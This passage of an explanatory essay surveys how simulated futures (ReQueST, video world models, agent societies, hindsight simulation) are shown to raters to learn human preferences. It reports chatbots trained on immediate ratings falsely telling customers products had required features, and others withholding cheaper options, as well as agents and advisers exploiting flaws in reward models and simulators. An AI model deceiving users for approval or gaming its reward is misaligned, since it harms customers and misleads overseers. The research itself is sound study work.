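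Twenty paid contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arena by keyboard, with instructions to look at everything from many angles and not to fall. The simulator learned from their 15,000 recordings, which contained about ten million frames.

Rating took only ten hours. Contractors drew a reward sketch under each 50-frame clip, a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment, instead of labelling steps one by one. Their instructions used a scale from −10 to 10, with the curve at 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, and 10 for an apple right in front of the agent. The curve had to drop straight to −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

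The first 500 sketches, which took eight hours, covered clips with random actions. The other 200, which took two hours, covered clips found by searching for the highest and lowest predicted reward. This search changed only the actions, and the simulator generated every later frame, so it worked like the λ = ∞ setting.

A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error in the real environment, learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate about two apples, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts, all of them falls by contractors while they were exploring. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its attempts.

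Removing every recording that contained a fall did not significantly change how safe the finished agent was, probably because the −10 rule let the reward model learn about the cliff from near misses. Rahtz and colleagues admit that some dangers have no near misses. For example, a porcelain cup that a robot holds over a stone floor is safe until the robot opens its grip.

The sketches also mattered. When raters instead used the labels good, unsafe and neutral, with "good" reserved for the moment of eating, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so few could be labelled "good", whereas a sketch gives some credit for every step towards an apple.

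In another version of the arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so it pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, whose reward came from human sketches, did the task at all.

### When raters cannot tell what they are seeing

The simulator had serious faults. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, the simulator put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had the agent start where it could see them.

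These faults affected the ratings directly. A contractor can't judge the distance to a flickering apple, and the predicted reward rose and fell with the flicker. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw 0 if a clip was too blurred to follow, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. But 0 was also the score for looking at a blank wall, so the reward model received the same number for clips where nothing mattered and clips the contractor couldn't make out. This does little harm when the blur might hide an apple, but it would do much more in a task where the blur might hide a disaster.

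More ratings would not have solved the problem, because the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. The simulator kept improving with more recordings, but even a version trained on 100,000 produced some blur, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute mainly to the simulator's design.

Kazantzidis and colleagues gave their raters a button for skipping unclear clips, which is better than giving those clips a zero. When two people judged the same 600 pairs of clips from a simulated racing game, both skipped 172 of them, or 29 per cent. Some of those clips contained objects or distortions that the simulator had invented, and others were simply hard to judge. But a simulator is least accurate where it has few recordings to learn from, so the clips that people skip will often be the unfamiliar ones that the study most needed them to judge.

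How good the simulator must be depends on what people are judging. Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained theirs on 25 recorded drives instead of 600. The retrained simulator could barely draw a bend, but people could still tell road from grass, and the resulting agent drove reasonably well. When they trained the simulator on only ten drives, the agent could hardly drive at all.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the relation between simulator and ratings into a formula. Let ε be the shortfall from the best possible behaviour that a user will accept, and ε_T the shortfall that the simulator's errors would cause even if the reward model were perfect. The number of comparisons people must make then grows in proportion to

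1 / (ε − ε_T)².

Suppose the user accepts a shortfall of 20 points. If the simulator's errors account for 10 of them, the remaining margin is 10. If they account for 15, the margin halves to 5 and people must make four times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows without limit as the simulator's share approaches 20, so in this analysis ratings cannot make up for a simulator that is too inaccurate.

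Their method also replaces the realism weight with a penalty for disagreement between several simulators, each trained on a different sample of the recordings. This may suit unusual futures better, because a rare event that the recordings cover well has a low log p but causes little disagreement, so the method barely penalises it. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, the method reached its target after 225 comparisons, against 642 when the comparisons used recorded patient histories. The penalty can miss errors, though, because simulators trained on samples of the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

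### Letting people drive, and letting them correct the simulator

Searching is slow. On the racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to construct one 50-step clip. The 75 clips used to train one of its best reward models took about four hours to compute, and the rater had to wait between rounds.

Their alternative is to let a person drive inside the simulator. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips they needed, and the person could leave the road on purpose without risking real harm. These clips scored 25.64 on a standard measure of diversity, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. With the same kind of labels, the resulting agent also drove better than ReQueST's, although the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

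People then compared pairs of clips. They first said whether each clip was safe, and gave a preference only if both were. If exactly one clip was safe, the reward model was trained towards a 100 per cent probability that it was better. If both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 75 per cent. A safety judgment therefore pushes a reward model that starts undecided, at 50 per cent, twice as hard as a preference does. After training, the car slowed down for bends and almost never touched the grass, but covered somewhat less distance.

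This is probably the better choice for a racing game, but it has an important drawback for learning what people value, because drivers only produce situations they think of. A search can find situations that nobody had considered but on which the reward models disagree, and ReQueST did reach some regions that the human driver missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider these likely to be rare situations that the agent need not prioritise, but rare situations such as the trolley problem can help show what people value. The researchers suggest starting with human drives and adding a few rounds of search, which would keep most of the time saved.

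Researchers can also ask people to rate how realistic a future is and use the ratings to repair the simulator. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) show a rater two simulated sequences and ask which is more physically plausible. As in Merker and colleagues' formula, the rater is more likely to choose the option with the higher score, but here the score is the sequence's log-likelihood under the simulator. The log p in ReQueST's formula is the same kind of quantity, but in *RENEW* the ratings change it.

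People have to be asked whether a future is realistic separately from whether it is good. In the paper's example, two simulated agents walk through a maze to the same goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three by passing through a wall. A person who judges performance may prefer the shorter route, which rewards the simulator's mistake. The same person would reject that route if asked whether it was realistic.

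Each realism rating carries little information. In small puzzle worlds, a simulator needed about a million ratings to learn as much as it did from 1,000 recorded steps. Ratings are more useful for refining a simulator that already works. In ten-by-ten mazes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues started with simulators that predicted 87.6 per cent of steps correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 93.2 per cent when questions were spread evenly, and to 97.2 per cent when they targeted places where the simulator was uncertain. A program with access to the true rules gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how well real people would do.

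Video models now provide much larger simulators. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), people watched eight-second imagined clips of a robot at work and marked each as a success or a failure. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's control program. The ratings put the versions in the right order but underestimated how often each one succeeded.

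The team also edited the opening image to add objects that were not in the control programs' training data. In one clip, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a banana instead. In others, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, or closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt the unsafe scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. The simulator still sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

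### From cliffs to societies

All of these simulators learned from recordings of the world they imitate, or of one much like it. No recordings exist of a country where AI systems do most of the work, so anyone simulating one has to train on other countries and other times, and log p then measures resemblance to the past. With a large λ, the search returns futures that differ little from the present. If λ is small, the search can exploit the simulator's errors, and nobody can check for those errors by observing the real country.

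As with GPT-4's stories about Article 50, this matters less if the aim is to learn what people value. A person can object to a town that nobody may leave without a program's permission, even if the story doesn't explain convincingly how the town got that way. Similarly, the trap got the right label even though it came after an impossible jump. A low realism weight is reasonable for this purpose, provided someone checks separately that raters can understand the scenes.

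The analogy is flawed, however, because a position in a trap is equally bad however the agent reached it, while the same surveillance system may be acceptable to people who voted for it and intolerable to people who had it forced on them. Raters are judging the history too, so at least the history has to make sense. For a decision, the whole path matters, so Pace and colleagues' formula applies, but nobody knows the value of ε_T.

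Raters also have less evidence to judge from. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognise danger when they see it, which is true of a cliff edge. Reddy and colleagues doubted that people could usefully judge an AI system that manages public transport or a long course of drug treatment, and they suggest giving raters AI assistance in such cases. Labelling each step also becomes harder, because a bad pension rule may look generous for thirty years, whereas a 50-frame clip shows the fall soon after the mistake.

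Using realism ratings to repair a social simulator looks doubtful for a similar reason. Bhamidipaty and colleagues rely on people expecting solid objects to stay solid, as even infants do. Nobody has an equally trustworthy sense of what happens to wages when machines can do most jobs. Realism ratings would pull the simulator towards what raters already believe, and the first futures it stopped generating might be the ones people most needed to consider fairly.

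Editing the opening scene seems more promising. Choromanski and colleagues changed one object in a familiar room and relied on what the video model had learned elsewhere about how objects behave. A researcher could similarly take a well-documented town, add one new institution, and rely on what a language model has learned about how people behave. The roboticists could check their model's predictions by buying the objects and recreating the scene, but a researcher could only partly check predictions about a town, using evidence such as a pilot scheme or a comparable change in the past.

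ReQueST's method for choosing what to show carries over more easily because it doesn't require images. A researcher could have a language model write several hundred short futures and score them with a handful of reward models trained on earlier ratings. Raters would then see the futures whose scores differ most between models, along with those that score highest and lowest. The high scorers are particularly important because an AI system trained on the reward model would try to bring them about. In the racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but drove much worse when both did, most likely because the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. A reward model for societies could learn an equally shallow rule, such as giving higher scores to futures that mention parks and children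 in their last paragraph. Researchers could look for such rules in the futures it scores highest.

The realism weight needs more care when the futures are text, because a language model's log p depends on the wording as well as the events. A coup described in flat newspaper prose can score as more likely than a routine council meeting described in verse. Having the model write all the futures in one plain style and at one length would remove much of the effect of wording before the search begins.

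## Interactive video worlds and simulated societies

Raters reading a written future see only what the writer described, but two other kinds of generator let them explore for themselves. An interactive video model generates a place frame by frame as the user moves through it. In a simulated society, many language-model agents act out the life of a town or market. The video model shows what a future might look like, while the simulated society produces events and, to some extent, institutions.

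### How a video world works, and why it drifts

The user starts with a picture or a description, then presses keys to move or types an event such as a storm. In their survey of the field, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, write the basic step roughly as

next frame ~ p(next frame | earlier frames and actions, current action, any new text or image).

Most models generate a short chunk of frames at a time, add it to the history and repeat. The formula resembles the one for ReQueST's simulators, with frames in place of states. A frame contains only what is in the camera's view, so it can omit things that affect what happens next, which a state is supposed to include.

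During basic training, the history is real video, but in use it is the model's own output, which has small errors. The model treats these errors as part of the scene and adds new ones. This accumulation of errors, called drift, makes colours saturate, textures smear and walls bend.

*LongForcing* (2026), from researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, describes drift with two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a sound scene degrades during the next stretch of video, and r the chance that a degraded scene recovers. If b is the chance that the scene is degraded now, the chance after the next stretch is

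b′ = (1 − b) × a + b × (1 − r).

As an invented example, suppose the chance that an intact scene degrades in each stretch, a, is 2 per cent. If scenes never recover, 87 per cent will have degraded after 100 stretches. If a share r of 8 per cent of degraded scenes recovers in each stretch, the degraded share levels off at a / (a + r) = 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 per cent. A model that makes errors can therefore still run for a long time if it can recover from them.

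### Training for recovery and for speed

Developers teach models to recover from errors by training them on imperfect histories. *Mix Forcing* (Gao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds light noise to the history half of the time. Alaya Lab collects the prediction errors made by the model in its open-source system, *AlayaWorld*, and inserts them into the model's training histories (full technical report, 2026).

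*LongForcing* lets the model generate about 20 seconds of its own video, compared with about five in the usual method, and has a second model, trained on long videos, assess all of it. The paper uses an example to prove that assessing only short stretches is not enough. One process produces the sequences 000, 011, 101 and 110 with equal chance, and another produces 001, 010, 100 and 111. Any two neighbouring digits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11 under both processes, yet the two never produce the same sequence. Raters who see only short clips of a future have the same problem, because each clip may look fine even though the government in the last one breaks a promise it made in the first.

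The longer training reduced drift, though less in interactive worlds than in videos made from a text prompt. On a drift index from 0 to 100, measured after 59 seconds, the score fell from 65 to 49 for interactive worlds and from 67 to 32 for text-prompted videos.

These models are also slow, because they make each chunk of video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In distillation, developers train a faster model to reach nearly the same result in far fewer steps. Distillation cut AlayaWorld's steps from about 30 to four. In *Mix Forcing*, a four-step model scored 70.9 for visual quality, against 71.1 for the 50-step version. Even so, *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) needed eight high-end graphics cards to reach 16 frames a second.

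A simulator's speed affects what people are willing to try. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), which announces a demo that streams explorable scenes to a browser at up to 15 frames a second, points out that long waits make users cautious, while fast responses mean that a bad idea wastes little time. Raters exploring a future should be free to try bad ideas, because a dull or frightening part of that future may be what they most need to see.

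### From minutes to a day

The length of these worlds has grown quickly, but the evidence behind the longest ones is thin.

Liu et al. and the AlayaWorld team both say that Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, runs at up to 24 frames a second and stays coherent for minutes, but neither group reports its own measurements.

*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents LingBot-World 2.0, which produced more than an hour of continuous video at 720p and 60 frames a second. Part of that frame rate comes from a program that inserts extra frames between the generated ones. The researchers judged quality by eye in a single session with 20 scenarios and saw no decline over the hour. They report no user study.

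Other tests of LingBot-World 2.0 are less favourable. *WorldProbe* (2026) ran ten public models for between 10 seconds and three minutes and found that LingBot-World 2.0's visual quality still fell over time, though less than half as fast as its predecessor's. *LongForcing*, which presents a competing model, also shows a decline, with garish colours and repeated textures appearing within ten minutes. In its one-minute tests, LingBot-World 2.0 had a control rate of 40 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for Genie 3 and 88 per cent for the paper's own model.

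In October, *Mix Forcing* reported one-hour runs, with picture quality scored by programs every five minutes. In 318 side-by-side trials, people preferred its model to rivals, but the test videos lasted only 8 to 35 seconds. *LongForcing* reported runs of up to 24 hours, and its evidence for that length is a series of snapshots. In a separate blinded study, 20 people each judged 20 pairs of videos. They preferred the model trained on longer stretches 72 per cent of the time and the one trained on shorter stretches 16 per cent, with the rest ties.

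When these teams used human raters, they asked them about picture quality, motion and whether the video followed instructions. No rater watched for an hour and then judged whether the world still made sense.

Companies have released several newer systems. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), published in September, describes a system that generates 720p video with sound in sessions of no preset length. Users can type actions such as a room flooding with water. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November that eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use Genie 4, which adds live audio and editing to what Genie 3 offered. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page calls it the company's most realistic and interactive world model yet. Sessions without a preset length may still drift, so researchers planning a rating study would have to test these systems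 over the length that raters will see.

### Remembering a place and remembering a change

The first *AlayaWorld* (2026) paper distinguishes loss of image quality from loss of consistency. The picture may decay as a user keeps walking forward, or it may stay sharp but the user may turn round and find that the scene has changed. LingBot-World 2.0 has the second problem. Its developers acknowledge that it tends to generate a new version of a place once the original has dropped out of its limited history.

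AlayaWorld deals with this by storing what the camera saw and where:

1. It saves each generated frame with the camera's position and an estimate of how far away every pixel is.
2. When the camera moves, it picks up to ten saved frames that together cover as much of the new view as possible.
3. It redraws their pixels from the new position and marks the areas that no saved frame shows.
4. It generates the next frames with this picture as a guide, and invents what belongs in the marked areas.
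5. It saves the new frames in turn.

This works well for a cathedral, but it can fail for anything the user has changed, because the saved frames show the place as it was. *From Pixels to States* (2026) gives the example of a player who demolishes a building, walks away and comes back to find it intact. The paper distinguishes memory that records the past from memory that estimates the present. People need the second kind to judge consequences. If a rater types that the town's factory has closed, walks round for ten minutes and returns to find smoke coming from its chimneys, they are no longer rating a world in which the factory closed.

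Events in a simulated world should also continue when the camera turns away. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests whether water keeps rising in a glass while the camera points elsewhere. Models that let the user steer the camera were strongly biased towards scenes in which nothing changes. In *MemoBench* (2026), which used 360 clips, no model scored above 0.6 for making objects reappear after they had left the view, and some models looked consistent only because they barely moved the camera. Making models larger does not seem to fix the problem: in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), a version of one video model with about ten times as many parameters as another did slightly worse at showing the right state when the camera returned (0.62 against 0.66).

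Even these scores may be too high. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such tests rely on a model to judge whether the object's return looks natural. In a busy scene, a car can come back in the wrong place and still look natural. A human rater could miss this too, unless the study tells the rater what should have happened. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests testing more directly by moving an object, spending a resource, changing a rule or setting off a delayed event, then going back to check the result. Of these, the rule change matters most for social futures. *Zing-0.5* (2026) likewise holds that a rule learned in one interaction should still apply in the next, but acknowledges that its model has no explicit mechanism for keeping such facts.

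One remedy is to store the state of the world outside the video model. In *Programmable World Model* (2026), a small engine keeps this record and the video model only draws it. *Oneira* (2026) uses a table of objects and their states, which a coding agent and an engine update after each interaction. When the factory closes, its entry changes to "closed", and the video model draws locked gates whenever the camera returns.

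This comes closer to the stricter definition of a world model proposed in *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which requires an intervention to leave a trace that constrains later predictions. The paper considers a convincing picture neither necessary nor sufficient. But a table that lists the factory as closed doesn't determine what happens to its workers, so the world also needs inhabitants who react.

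### How an agent society runs

The best-known agent society is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. An ordinary program records the state of the town, including where everyone is and whether the coffee machine is on. At each turn, the program gives an agent a description of what is nearby, a language model writes what the agent does next, and the program updates the record.

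Each agent has a log of everything it has observed, which soon grows too long for a language model to read usefully at once. Before an agent acts, the program scores each entry for recency, importance and relevance, and gives the model the highest-scoring ones. The model also periodically draws broader conclusions from the log, such as that a neighbour cares about her research, and stores them as new entries. The agents plan their days and revise the plans when something happens. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed on the invitation, and five of the twelve invited agents came.

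Lasting changes are hard for video models but easy for simulated societies, where a program can record them. If an agent spends ten dollars, the program subtracts ten dollars. But agents can still make mistakes about details that nobody wrote down. Some Smallville agents entered shops after closing time. Others walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because it was in a dormitory and the language model treated it as shared.

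Larger institutions also work only if the developers build them. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera had agents in the game Minecraft pay taxes under a constitution and vote on amendments to it. The agents could change the tax because the developers had built a tax, a vote and an amendment procedure, but they could not challenge it because the developers had not built a court. Language models can describe courts, so an agent might still announce that it is suing. The lawsuit would have no effect unless the program contained a judge whose rulings move money or restrict what others may do.

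The order in which a simulation processes its agents can act as an institution, because it can determine who gets scarce goods. If two agents want the last flat in town and the program always processes agents in the same order, the same one gets it every time. A rater would see an unfair housing market that nobody intended to simulate. Shuffling the order in each round removes that bias, but it also allocates the flat by lottery, which is another assumption about how housing works.

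Simulating more agents helps with some questions. *AgentSociety*, by Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), simulated more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane. A population of 10,000 can have a much fuller income distribution than a town of 25. Adding agents does not add institutions, however, and if one language model writes them all, its tendencies, such as keeping conversations friendly, affect the whole population.

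### Turning a run into something to rate

A finished simulation run produces a database. If 100 agents each produce 500 words a day, the database will contain about 18 million words after a simulated year, so someone has to choose which parts to show raters.

A transcript is closest to what happened, but it can cover only a few conversations, and whoever picks them can make the same town seem kind or cruel. One fair method is to pick agents at random, add extra agents from the poorest tenth so that the sample does not miss hardship by chance, and follow each for a day.

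A summary covers the whole run, but a language model usually writes it and may supply causes that are not in the run, much as GPT-4 supplied the effects of Article 50. Researchers can reduce this risk by requiring every sentence of the summary to cite entries in the record and by checking a sample of the citations.

Indicators such as median rent, unemployment or the number of evictions can be taken directly from the simulation's record and are easy to compare between runs. They are probably the best format for policy decisions, if the simulation is trustworthy. They are less useful for learning what raters value, because a rater who reads that evictions rose by 12 per cent has to imagine what an eviction in this town involves.

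The last option is to let the rater walk through the town. In the Smallville study, 100 evaluators watched a replay of an agent's life and could look through its memories. They then ranked different versions of its answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Raters could use the same set-up to judge whether the agent's life was a good one. However, a rater sees only a few streets and may not meet anyone who has been evicted. Also showing the rater a page of indicators would partly make up for that.

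A single run also shows only one possible outcome. The agents' words are partly random, so a second run from the same start may end differently. If evictions rise in six runs out of ten, showing raters only one run is equally misleading whether or not evictions rise in it.

### What each medium leaves out

| What the rater is judging | Video world | Agent society |
|---|---|---|
| How a place looks and sounds | Shown directly, including details nobody specified | Described in words, if at all |
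| What the law permits | Visible only in signs or staged events | Present if the designers built in the law and its enforcement |
| Incomes and prices | Hinted at by clothes and shopfronts | Exact, if the program keeps accounts |
| Who holds power | Hinted at by uniforms or guards | Visible in which agents can change the rules |
| What it is like to live there | A visitor's impression | Generated accounts by the agents |

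A video model could generate identical frames for two future towns with very different economies. Both towns have the same clean street, trams and people outside cafés, but in one the residents own the machines that do most of the work, while in the other a single company owns them and can cut off anyone's income. A rater who saw only the video would have no basis for rating them differently. Similarly, when a user types that a room floods, water appears, but the video does not show who has to pay for the damage.

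Video also has to show details that a text can leave open. *Reconstructing Persistent Worlds from Narratives for Narrative-Grounded Interactive Experiences* (2026) notes that stories rarely specify where everything is, how places connect or what people can do there, so anyone who turns a story into an explorable world has to decide these things. Raters who read a text fill the gaps differently from one another, while a video model fills them in the same way for everyone who sees that rendering. Ratings of the video may therefore agree more closely, but partly because everyone is reacting to the same details the model added, such as sunny weather.

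No study appears to have had people rate unfamiliar social futures in either kind of world. The video studies asked about image quality and control, the Smallville evaluators judged believability, and *AgentSociety* surveyed its own agents. So we don't yet know whether walking through a simulated future changes how people judge its laws or only how much they like how it looks.

A fairly small experiment could test whether video helps people judge a simulated society's rules. Researchers would write two sets of rules for the same town and make a sunny and a grey video of each. Each rater would see one of the four videos, with the rules explained in plain words. If the weather affected ratings more than the rules did, the video would be misleading raters. If the rules affected ratings more than they did in a separate group that read only the text, the video would be worth making.

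The two media could also be combined, with an agent society generating the facts, a state table storing them and a video model rendering them. The rater would see locked gates because the factory had closed in the simulation. Such a system would combine the errors of both, and the video could make a badly reasoned society look convincing. Until someone has tested it, a written account of the institutions with a few still pictures seems safer for judging how a society is run. Interactive video is better suited to futures where raters are judging the physical surroundings, such as a street full of delivery robots.

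## Showing simulated outcomes before asking for a judgment

So far, people have mostly rated futures directly. But researchers often want people to judge a plan or a piece of advice by the future it would lead to. Someone who rates advice as soon as they hear it can only rate the results they expect, and the adviser has just influenced those expectations.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton propose a remedy in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The person acts on the advice, a model simulates what happens next, and someone gives a rating only after that. Waiting for real results would be better in principle, but it is slow. Denton, Davani and colleagues point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that it is also hard to trace a long-term outcome to one model behaviour, because so much else happens in a person's life. Training therefore still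 relies heavily on ratings of single responses.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can earn a good rating by finding one or by falsely saying that an ordinary set has 8K. If the customer rates the conversation before the set arrives, both approaches work equally well, and the false claim works even when the shop has no 8K sets.

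Liang and colleagues distinguish two quantities. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Each sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. U(s) is how well things go for the customer in that state, by the customer's own standards and given what the customer does. The two formulas differ only in whether they weight each state by b(s), the probability the customer gives it after the conversation, or p(s), the probability the simulator predicts.

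In an invented example, U is 1 if the set the customer buys has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who trusts the chatbot may put the chance of 8K at 95 per cent, which gives a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the simulator assigns it a 5 per cent chance, the hindsight value is −0.9. More assurances from the chatbot can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, provided the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims.

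The conversation may still change the simulated outcome by changing what the customer buys, which is the purpose of advice.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot sees a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement.

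For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 training preferences from Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model that played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two shops had given better service. Some of the smaller chatbot models learned from preferences given right after the conversation, while others learned from preferences given once the customer had found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

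In one example, the customer wants 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions has it. The chatbot trained on immediate preferences says that two of them do, while the one trained with hindsight says that none does, so the customer can leave without buying anything.

The researchers defined a score called true utility to measure what customers actually got. A purchase without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K and the two TVs that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

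When chatbots were trained on immediate preferences, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. One shopping chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71 per cent of its simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Training on hindsight preferences instead gave a satisfaction of only 0.41 but a true utility of 0.18, which is slightly better than never buying anything. A company that compared the two chatbots by satisfaction alone would have chosen the first, even though it misled most of its customers.

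True utility fell to −0.71 with online training, in which the chatbot keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. It fell less, to −0.51, when the chatbot learned only from the stored comparisons. This difference fits the earlier point that a system drifts towards whatever a reward model overrates.

### The study with people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with an assigned requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate preferences, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants decided what to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

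| Chatbot trained with | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preferences | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column is the most worrying because the two groups were about equally satisfied before they knew the outcome, so ratings based on the conversation alone did not show which chatbot was misleading people. For the chatbot trained on immediate preferences, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

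This is good evidence that training with hindsight produces a more honest shopping adviser, but it doesn't show that people judge well when a model has simulated the outcome, because the participants learned the true features of what they had bought. All the training preferences also came from a model rather than people. In a separate check, the model's choice matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a rater that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

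Hindsight training also left one kind of deception in place. Suppose a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models have them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 model and calls it the only suitable one. The customer buys it and the racks adjust as promised, so the customer doesn't learn from the outcome that the cheaper model also had them. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, and they also tested a version in which the customer gets the full information afterwards. The same problem would arise with social plans, because someone who sees how one plan turned out can't tell whether a rejected plan would have done better unless the researcher simulates that plan too.

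### When the adviser also narrates the outcome

The theory behind the method requires the simulator to be independent of the chatbot's advice. An inaccurate simulator makes the ratings less accurate, but if its errors are the same whatever the chatbot says, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the outcome. When the simulator is a language model, the researchers suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

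The chatbot's own model can serve as the simulator. When the researchers used that small model to simulate outcomes, true utility still reached 0.12. They collected the preferences before training the chatbot on them, so its later tendency to seek approval could not have influenced the simulations.

The argument fails if one system proposes a plan, narrates its results and is rewarded when people approve. The probabilities p(s) then come from the same system that gives the advice, and training can inflate them just as it inflated b(s). Suppose a system proposes two pension plans for a town. If raters saw the true results, they would give plan A 6 out of 10 and plan B 4. The system narrates each plan several times, and in one version of plan B the fund never runs short. Raters give that version 9. Training then makes the system more likely to propose plan B and to narrate in that style. This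 can happen without any intention to deceive, because the narrations vary by chance and training on approval favors the rosiest ones.

Showing people overly hopeful simulated outcomes may be worse than asking for an immediate rating. People who have only heard a plan know that its results are a guess, but those who have read a detailed account of the next thirty years may feel that they have seen the results. Generators can be too hopeful even without a reward for approval, as GPT-4 may have been about Article 50, but such a reward makes the problem grow with training.

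### Separating a plan from its sales pitch

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from purchases to the effects of advice on society. A language model reads a question and an answer, and lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer. It then lists what could follow from those events, and so on, labelling each event with its likelihood, timing and severity. Next, it identifies the groups of people affected and describes their likely concerns. The model that gave the answer uses all this to revise it. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the revised answers over those of the strongest competing method in more than 70 per cent of comparisons on average.

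In this method, the simulator reads the full advice, and in one experiment the same model gave the advice and predicted its consequences. This could bias the predictions in favor of the advice, but the risk is limited because the method is designed to find harm and nobody rewarded the simulator for favorable predictions. The risk would become serious if developers trained the simulator on the approval that the final answers received.

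Researchers can't avoid showing the simulator some of the plan. A shopping simulator needs only the customer's choice of television, but a simulator of a pension law needs the text of the law. It doesn't need the arguments for the law. Most plans mix provisions, which somebody will carry out, with promises about results, and researchers can remove the promises before the simulation starts. Sometimes the two are hard to separate. "An independent court will review every decision" looks like a provision, but it also promises that the court will stay independent, which is one of the things the simulation should test.

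There is little evidence that these simulations are accurate. Sun and colleagues tested their simulator against a real event only once, with a question based on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. They removed the names and dates, and the simulator predicted an investigation and a public outcry. But the model may have recognised such a famous scandal from the description alone. When the researchers classified the errors in their simulated chains of events, 71.6 per cent concerned cause and effect, which matters most when someone uses a simulation to judge a plan.

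### Independent simulators that favour the wrong plan

An adviser has no incentive to influence an independent simulator, but it can still learn which plans the simulator overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another that is actually better. The paper proves that such reversals exist for practically any imperfect simulator, provided the system can vary its behaviour freely. An adviser trained on simulated outcomes will tend to find these reversals, much as ReQueST's search exploited weaknesses in reward models when it wasn't constrained to realistic images.

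*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an example in which the simulator's error favours the worse option every time. Option 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and option 2 only 30 per cent. Each option also has ten details that make no difference to success. Each detail occurs 10 per cent of the time under option 1 and 90 per cent under option 2. A crude simulator has only one probability per option to cover both success and the details, and the best fit is the average:

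- option 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16
- option 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85

The simulator therefore predicts success far more often for the worse option. This happens because it fitted the ten details closely and the one fact that mattered poorly, not because it had any incentive to favor that option. A simulator of towns could fail in a similar way if it learned a lot about street life and very little about whether pension funds stay solvent.

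Real results can help correct such errors. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a simulator to predict how research proposals will turn out, and trains a second model to write proposals that the simulator predicts will do well. The simulator ranked pairs of proposals correctly 61 to 69 per cent of the time. Running some of the proposals and adding the results to the simulator's records limited how much it overestimated later ones, but nobody can do this for a society that doesn't exist yet.

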